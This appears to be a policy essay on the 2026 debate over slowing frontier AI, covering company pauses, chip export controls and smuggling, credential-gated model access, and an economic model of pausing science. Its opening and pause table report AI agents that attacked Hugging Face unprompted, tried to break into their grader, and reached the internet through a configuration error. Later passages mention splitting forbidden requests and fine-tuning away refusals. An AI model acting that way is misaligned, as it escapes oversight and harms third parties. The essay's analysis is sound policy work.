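Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in July. During a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. They also tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

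Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted developers to take enough time over alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, but he did not want training to stop.

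*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk agreed in general but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding a model protects the public from some misuse but does little about the dangers Amodei described, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working in an internal test, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

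Both companies have since given evaluators access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants a much stricter policy, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not granted the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, and AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that its 308 words contain no deadlines or penalties. Anthropic kept releasing models, one the day before the accord and another on 7 October, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

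Product launches are weak evidence about the pace of research, because a company may have trained the models months earlier. An estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is more informative, because Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR concluded in the autumn that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to help from AI. The estimate shows how much acceleration any restraint would have to offset, but the comparison covers a whole year, so it can't show whether Anthropic had slowed since September.

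### Worried researchers and their work

Many AI researchers think their field is dangerous, but they disagree about whether slower progress would be better. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. If AI comes to outperform people at every task, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Asked what speed of progress would make them most hopeful for humanity, about 35% chose a slower one, about 38% chose a faster one, and the rest chose the current speed. A researcher can consistently believe that AI might cause human extinction and that it should come sooner, if the expected benefits seem large enough or delay seems unlikely to make it safer. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions.

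Two people have presented the arguments to researchers in person. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022 and contacted them again some months later. About half reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said they had done something new in their work as a result. These results are self-reported, and the new actions may have been small. Marius Hobbhahn, who had talked to more than 100 academics, reported in 2022 that discussing concrete technical problems worked better than sounding alarmed. He also thought that career incentives kept interested people from changing their research. His conclusions are personal impressions without a comparison group, but surveys of life scientists had similar findings about career pressure.

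Researchers have also resigned. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. Public statements may therefore understate how many employees are worried.

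Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks this brought safety concerns to the general public shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. Drawing public attention is probably the main effect a resignation can have, since a rich company can hire a replacement. Some who leave also take their skills to another developer. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and then joined Anthropic.

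Amodei describes a less dramatic way for staff to influence companies. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that these companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits mention the practice only because they want to fit in. Either way, this method spreads practices that are compatible with rapid growth and gives companies no reason to do less research.

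### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work in 2026. The companies themselves are the main source for what they stopped.

| Time | What stopped | What preceded it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Part of OpenAI's training of its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned training run |
| August | Anthropic's outside tests of hacking ability and its riskier training exercises | Break-ins at three organisations by its models during badly configured tests | Several weeks |
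| September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | Less than two weeks |
| November to January | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

In August 2026, Siegler compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, except that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). OpenAI used the September pause to strengthen its defences and resumed training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

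In the last and most unusual pause in the table, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to guard the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

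Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It looks smaller compared with the speed of progress. If Anthropic is advancing twice as fast as before, it now makes what used to be a year's progress in six months, and a complete six-week stop would lengthen that to seven and a half months.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait about 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every four months, the 14-day wait would take up about 12% of each cycle and the legal wait between half and three quarters, so the voluntary version is mostly a trial of the method.

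Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its sale of shares. After the sale, Amodei presented the same delay as an example of responsibility. The critic concedes that the prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement there could bring legal penalties. A stronger objection is that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safe enough and which research is exempt from the 14-day rule as safety work. Embedded evaluators could check both decisions if they have enough access.

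Incidents seem to have done more than appeals to cause these pauses. The public letters of 2023 and 2025 led to no pauses, whereas OpenAI halted training within days of the September incident. Even the employees' letter came out less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. No separate incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but Amodei had named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Similarly, the war did more than persuasion to make American physicists accept secrecy in 1940. The appeals still helped by giving executives a proposal to adopt once events had alarmed them.

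### Why it is harder to hold back from AI

Anthropic raised a record $81 billion by selling shares in November. It has to explain any delay to its investors, and it warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each may want everyone to slow down but would lose by slowing down alone. An agreement among the companies to slow down might break competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News.

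AI research also has no agreed line between safe and dangerous work. The American rules on virus experiments list seven outcomes that researchers should avoid, but training that makes an AI model better at finding software faults helps both defenders and attackers. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Altman and Brockman didn't say what should happen to a company that broke the limit.

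People who favour slowing down reply that only a few companies matter. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier, and two firms can reach an agreement much more easily than hundreds can. This is true for now, but Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If the leaders paused for longer than that, more companies would reach the frontier.

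Even a temporary delay could be useful. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models. Studying those models is also an answer to the question he raised in 2023 about what to do with the extra time. He can't know how much alignment research a year would allow.

The fear of being overtaken depends partly on how quickly others would discover cheating. Suppose the leading companies agree to pause and one secretly resumes training. It gains a six-month lead if nobody notices for six months, but only a two-week lead if an evaluator inside the company reports it after two weeks and the others resume too. Evaluators could therefore make a pause among American companies much more stable. They can't do the same for Chinese laboratories unless China admits them, and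 a worldwide agreement would need other checks, such as tracking AI chips.

### Proposals for a worldwide halt

Aaron Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries agreed to pause, others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the pause worldwide. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce it, for decades if necessary.

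The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only with its approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit. People could keep using existing models.

Limits on computing would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed fell by two-thirds every year, after three years a legal training run would achieve as much as one 27 times larger does today. The plan therefore also forbids work on AI algorithms that leads towards superintelligence, and work that would make violations harder to detect. Inspectors would interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers.

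Restricting research is the hardest part of the plan to carry out. An algorithm that brings superintelligence closer may also make a harmless medical model cheaper, and a researcher can develop some ideas with little equipment. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions would be narrow but expect that the list might grow. A decades-long ban that covers descriptions of general methods would have trouble meeting the free-speech standard that Evans and colleagues recommend for dual-use biology.

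Scher and colleagues acknowledge their proposal's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the powers needed for enforcement could help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is a substantial chance of extinction. A reader who thinks extinction is far less likely would have good reason to reject the proposal. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

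Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with three other courses. In the first, the American government races to build advanced AI and control it alone. In the second, the government continues to regulate lightly, and in the third, rival states slow each other down by threatening sabotage. In their own judgement, the risk of losing control of AI is low only under a coordinated halt, although they admit that a halt is difficult to implement and not a complete strategy.

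Barnett and Scher's more practical suggestion is an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical systems that would let governments halt AI development if they chose to. They think even people who doubt the danger should want this option. The employees requested something very similar in July 2026, although many of them would probably use it only to slow development. People who disagree about a halt could therefore build the same monitoring system together. Opponents may reasonably worry that a government will find other uses for such a system once it exists.

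### The case against slowing down

Opponents argue that every year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented, though nobody would know who those people were. Amodei, who shares this concern, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Some critics of the 2023 letter added that a pause would also delay finding out how new models go wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the letter to the medieval Church asking for a six-month halt to the printing press.

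Stopping AI research would forgo some benefits, but how many depends heavily on what stops. During a delay in training new models, doctors and scientists could keep using existing ones, and safety researchers could keep studying them. A halt of several decades would forgo far more benefits.

The American government's main argument against slowing down is that it would hand economic and military power to China, whose AI might be no safer. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would be won by building, not by worrying about safety. Alberto reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not get ahead. He wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that American companies can give up some of their lead to work on safety.

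Amodei proposes to cooperate with China on safety while holding back its AI industry, which makes an agreement harder to reach. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described his proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The charge is self-serving, but Amodei does want to hold back China's industry, and officials in Beijing can hardly overlook that.

Other critics think the leading companies want regulation because it will protect them from competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get the rules it wanted. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has made a similar charge against the safety campaign as a whole. Safety rules do cost a small company proportionally more, as they did in pathogen research. Amodei says the rules he proposes should apply only to companies at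 or near the frontier, but he leaves it to regulators to decide which companies those are. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while the public is watching this debate closely.

There are financial interests on both sides of the debate. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site *Semafor*, argues that slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects the call to slow down, and his company earns more when others train more models. Neither man's argument nor Huang's financial interest is much evidence of whether the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents was a warning of something worse.

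Amodei no longer relies on persuasion alone. In his second essay, he calls for a federal law that would require testing, limit AI self-improvement and let states go further. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. But Trump has rejected a slowdown and could veto such a law.

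## Artificial intelligence: controls on chips and on access to models

President Trump refused to slow American AI companies in 2026, but his government was already limiting which chips their Chinese competitors could buy. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat these chips like enriched uranium, tracking where they are and keeping them away from "rogue actors". AI companies have also begun to let only approved users access the most dangerous abilities of finished models.

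### How chips compare with uranium

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones in Taiwan. TSMC needs machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the American research group Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

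*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment. More chips let a developer train a model sooner, just as more enrichment capacity lets a state produce the uranium for a bomb sooner. The usual unit for comparing chips is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which at typical efficiency would take about five years on 16 H100s and about seven hours on 100,000.

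A cluster of that size is hard to hide. Including cooling, it draws about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph the substations. But 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, fit in one cabinet. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that nobody be allowed to keep more than 16 outside a monitored facility. They propose looking for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

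*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation but cannot detect chips this way. This difference is limited, because highly enriched uranium is also easy to hide. The number of objects is a bigger difference. Nvidia shipped an estimated 2.2 million AI chips to the Chinese market alone in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

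### The American export rules

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and officials tightened the limits a year later. In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is stronger than the chips Nvidia had designed to meet the limits. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could ship at most half as many H200s to China as to American customers, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff. Sales of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained illegal.

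The Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, also restricted H200 imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the three months to 25 October 2026, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia stopped these shipments without giving a reason.

Until that month, the American rules covered selling chips but not renting them out, so a Chinese company could legally use banned chips in a Malaysian data centre to train a model over the internet. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites a think tank's estimate that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

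A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, it needs permission then. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At typical efficiency, a customer just below it could still perform 10^24 operations in under six weeks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that without checks on customers, the American government could not know how Chinese companies were using this computing power.

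Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. He has an interest in relaxing the rule, but his complaint suggests that rented chips were hard to replace.

### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling vary widely, partly because, as Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* stresses, they measure different things. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men over servers worth about $510 million that had allegedly gone to China within a few weeks in 2025. The research organisation C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments in trade records, worth only $13.4 million. Both figures cover only what investigators found.

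Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which tries to include what they missed, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the smuggled chips need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* calculates that this would be about 1.5 million chips if all were recent Blackwell models. Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

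In October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion of its chips insignificant. Two months later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

In the March case, prosecutors say, the smugglers showed inspectors replicas of the missing servers. Chips that report their location could make this deception harder. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a trusted computer within a one-millisecond round trip must be less than 100 kilometres away. A replica could not answer if each real chip held its own secret key.

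The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify where their chips are. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since made some foreign data centres use its tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those in use. Neither the tool nor the bill would let anyone switch off a stolen chip. Foster plans to propose that advanced chips check for a valid licence before they connect, which would give governments much more power over both honest owners and smugglers.

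### Chinese progress under the rules

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. In the same year, Chinese chipmakers supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China, and Nvidia supplied 55%, down from about 95% before the restrictions. This shift supports Huang's argument that the rules help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. But most Chinese chips are weaker, and China cannot buy the ultraviolet machines it needs to make better ones in large numbers.

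The best Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than one would expect from these numbers. Amodei estimated in 2026 that they were 6 to 12 months behind in most cases, and Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that they had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power should trail by about two years. Chinese developers have done better, probably because they also learn from published research, train on the answers of American models, and smuggle or rent chips.

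In November 2026 researchers reported numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggested their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. If so, the developers apparently preferred banned American chips to the domestic ones they could buy freely, which suggests that export controls can still slow them. Training on Blackwell chips wouldn't prove that anyone broke the law, because the developers could have rented the chips abroad before the new rule.

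### Are chips a good control point?

Restricting an input can prevent a dangerous technology only if the technology can't be made without it. Training a leading model requires a lot of computing power, but not the newest chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American export limits. The chip time for the final run was worth about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments and failed attempts.

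Advanced chips are very hard to make and will probably remain so for some years, but the number needed to train a model of a given capability is falling. If a model requires 100,000 chips today and researchers cut the requirement by two-thirds every year, another developer could train an equally capable one with about 3,700 chips after three years and about 410 after five. The American rule lets a foreign data centre rent up to 760 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, so the cluster needed after five years would fall below the threshold. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to watch far more buildings.

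Governments can detect large clusters of chips well but single chips poorly, and they may be slow to act on what they find. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips to China, was under investigation from 2024. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a quarrel with China.

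AI chips have far more legitimate users than highly enriched uranium does, and those users have no safer substitute. Export rules deal with this by limiting sales only to particular countries and exempting particular uses. The November rule, for example, exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. A worldwide limit on training would be much harder to administer.

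Restricting chips is therefore a good way to delay the most demanding training runs by a few years, but it does little to keep an ability scarce once someone has trained a model that has it.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights. Users can then run it without the developer's supervision, or train it a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

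Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released openly in 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, five times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, but a single H100 chip can run it. Once a model is openly released, restricting the chips used for training no longer helps, just as guarding uranium enrichment plants wouldn't help if people could copy a finished bomb for free.

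Most leading Chinese models are open, so the gap between American and Chinese models is also a rough estimate of how long American companies can control access to a new ability. If the gap is 6 to 12 months, a company that restricts a dangerous ability gives defenders about that long to prepare. That period could be longer if developers deliberately leave the ability out of open models, or shorter if somebody steals the weights of a closed model.

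The government seems to rely only on chip controls for now. The November rule abolished a licence requirement for exporting model weights. Officials had never enforced the requirement, and it did not cover published weights. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear an American ban on their open models. Such a ban would stop law-abiding companies from using them, but anyone planning an attack could still download a copy.

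### Restricted releases

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a few users and widens access as it learns more about the dangers. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce false news. It published a small version in February and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a more serious case. OpenAI said it was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety policy. The company offered the model to selected organisations first and then to paying customers, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers received those abilities in full. Defenders in that group can use the model to find and repair software faults before attackers have a similar tool. But a repair does not protect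 hospitals and water companies that take years to install it, so a head start of several months will benefit well-run organisations most.

In biology, companies mostly filter individual answers. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used classifiers, separate programs that read questions and answers, to block its most capable models from helping with biological weapons. Such filters work well on openly harmful requests but have more trouble with questions that a vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask in the same words.

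### Matching answers to credentials

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user who asks a model which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Whether it is safe to answer depends on who is asking and why. A company that sees only the text of the request has to guess at both, and the user can lie. An attacker can also split a forbidden request into several innocent-looking questions, each of which the model will answer.

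Wybitul proposes that companies sort sensitive knowledge into categories and require a different credential for each. In one example, anyone could ask about basic biology, but questions about common gene-editing methods would require proof of identity, and those about viral surface proteins a certificate for work with dangerous pathogens. When the model begins to answer, the system identifies the category and checks the user's credentials. It could then answer the question, refuse and name the missing credential, or, in doubtful cases, answer and keep a record for review.

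An identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring credentials for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. Existing classifiers wrongly refuse about 0.5% of queries.

The proposal is weakest on the technical side. Nobody has tested how well a system can sort answers into such categories. Separate models for different users would be secure, because the public model would lack the dangerous knowledge, but a company might need dozens of them. Wybitul also suggests confining each kind of knowledge to its own part of a single model, so that any use of it could be detected, but this idea is entirely theoretical. Filters that read the output already exist, but they are often less capable than the model they check, and attackers can exploit the difference.

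Checking credentials also confirms who someone is without revealing what they intend to do. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an experienced researcher who would have passed almost any check.

### Who is left out

University researchers fell behind companies in AI long before governments controlled chips. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Apoorv Khandelwal of Brown University led a 2024 survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Only 10% had access to Nvidia's H100 chips, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at 3 out of 5 or lower.

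Money explains most of this gap, since no American rule stops a US university from buying H100s. The limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would not affect a department with eight, but a larger university cluster would have to be monitored. Public computing centres could reduce the gap and make monitoring easier. Since 2024, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot scheme that gives academics computing time, though far less than a leading company uses.

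Academics also depend on open models because they can examine and change the weights. A rule against publishing weights would leave them to study leading models mainly without the weights, through whatever access the companies allowed.

The average rate of wrongful refusals is low, but the rate among biologists may be much higher. If questions about pathogens make up 0.85% of all queries and accounted for every wrongful refusal, an overall rate of 0.5% would mean that the system refused well over half of the legitimate questions in that field. The true share is lower, because filters also refuse harmless questions about other subjects. Companies could settle the question by publishing refusal rates for each field.

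Researchers in other countries face barriers at both stages. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies there if they report every month. A Malaysian university therefore needs a licence for chips that an American-owned company nearby can install without one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip designers based in Israel, an American ally, will face immediate disruption unless they already have special approval.

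*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let countries buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted safety and security inspections. Clear conditions would be fairer than decisions made case by case in Washington. But small countries with no plans to build dangerous AI would still have to pay for compliance.

Requiring credentials to use models could exclude the same people again. A Nigerian virologist may have worked with Lassa virus for years without holding a certificate that an American company recognises. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and reviewing such cases by hand. Users everywhere would also give up some privacy, because the system would link their names to their questions.

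### Refusing everyone or serving everyone

Without selective access, a company has to either answer a sensitive question for everyone or refuse everyone. Suppose 10,000 people ask such a question and ten of them mean harm. Refusing everyone denies the answer to 9,990 honest users, and answering everyone helps ten attackers. If a credential check admits 90% of the honest users and one of the ten attackers, 999 honest users are refused and one attacker gets the answer.

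Whether this is an improvement depends on what the company would do otherwise. Wybitul argues that if the company would refuse everyone, credentials can only help, because users who can't pass the check are no worse off. This is nearly right, but in the example one attacker also gains. If the company would otherwise answer everyone, the check takes help away from 999 people, many of them students, amateurs and scientists in poor countries. The danger then has to be serious enough to justify that loss. It probably is for detailed help with altering pandemic viruses, but not for most of what biologists want to know.

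The case for a credential check also weakens once an open model can give the same answer. An attacker can then avoid the check by downloading that model, while honest users of the supervised model still have to prove who they are. Companies should review each restriction whenever a strong open model appears, and lift those that no longer withhold anything.

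## Slowing science as a whole: a calculation of costs and benefits

Controls on chips, DNA orders and virus experiments work only if somebody recognises the danger in advance. Slowing science as a whole would also delay discoveries whose dangers nobody has foreseen, but it would delay new medicines and the other benefits of research too. Clancy built an economic model to compare these effects, with engineered pandemics as the only danger. He leaves out AI because companies now drive its progress, while basic biology still depends mainly on universities.

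### What a year of science is worth

The model compares a world in which science continues as usual with one in which all research pauses for a year. In both worlds, small groups eventually become able to engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Clancy calls the period that follows the "time of perils" and assumes it begins around 2038. The pause postpones it by a year, but the world loses a year's discoveries.

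The danger would arrive much faster than the benefits. An engineered virus could cross the world in weeks, but Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps through AI, that past trends no longer help predict the effects of research. The chance that those trends still apply after 74 years is 22%, so his model gives the benefits much less weight than the danger.

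He illustrates the trade-off with a parent who can delay the time of perils by a year. In this example, each dangerous year carries an added chance *d* of dying in an engineered pandemic. If the child dies in the extra year, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. The benefits of research come too late for the child, but they improve the grandchild's life by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The expected loss equals these benefits when 2*d* is 0.386%, or *d* is about 0.2%.

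The full model, which covers the whole population, gives a break-even added risk of about 0.15%. In a more realistic version, where health gains shrink as lives get longer, it is 0.13%. An added risk of 0.15% would mean about 12 million deaths every year, somewhat more than the 10 million excess deaths that *The Economist* attributed to covid in 2021. If the added risk is below the break-even value, and extinction is impossible, the pause does more harm than good.

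Clancy measures the return on science by comparing a dollar spent on research with a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. Without a time of perils, the research dollar does 331 times as much good in the simple model and 69 times as much in the realistic one. He prefers the realistic model and puts the return at about 70 in his summary and about 60 in his conclusions.

The benefits are uncertain too. Clancy attributes half of the gains in life expectancy directly to science, and assumes that stopping research for a year would cut that year's technological progress by a quarter. He admits that part of the second estimate is somewhat arbitrary, but still thinks the break-even risk probably lies between 0.1% and 0.4%. The forecasts of the danger differ by far more than that.

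### From forecasts to a yearly risk

Those forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which subject experts debated long-term dangers with superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. After the debate, the median superforecaster put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period at 0.25% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. The median biosecurity expert gave 1.22% and 8% for the same dates.

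The yearly risk between 2030 and 2050 can be calculated from the chances that no such pandemic happens by 2030 and by 2050. For the superforecasters, these are 99.75% and 98.5%. Dividing the second by the first gives a 98.75% chance of no such pandemic in the 20 years in between. The twentieth root of 98.75% is about 99.94%, so the risk is about 0.06% a year. For the experts, the chances are 98.78% by 2030 and 92% by 2050, which give a 93.14% chance for the 20 years and a risk of about 0.35% a year. Clancy gets the same results with the same method in his appendix. Treating the risk as continuous instead of yearly would raise the experts' figure to 0.36%.

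Clancy converts these chances of a pandemic into each person's added chance of dying in one. He first adjusts for the possibility that AI transforms society, or that something else ends it, before the pandemic can happen. He then subtracts the existing risk. Finally, he assumes that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kills 2% on average, and that a larger one short of extinction kills 20%. The added risk of death comes to 0.0021% a year using the superforecasters' figures and 0.0385% using the experts', both well below the break-even level. These risks are equivalent to about 170,000 and 3.1 million expected deaths a year.

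Clancy counts no deaths from pandemics that kill less than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people), but including them probably wouldn't change the answer. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI helped many more science undergraduates make viruses as complex as influenza, the yearly chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or about a thousandth of the break-even level.

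### When extinction counts

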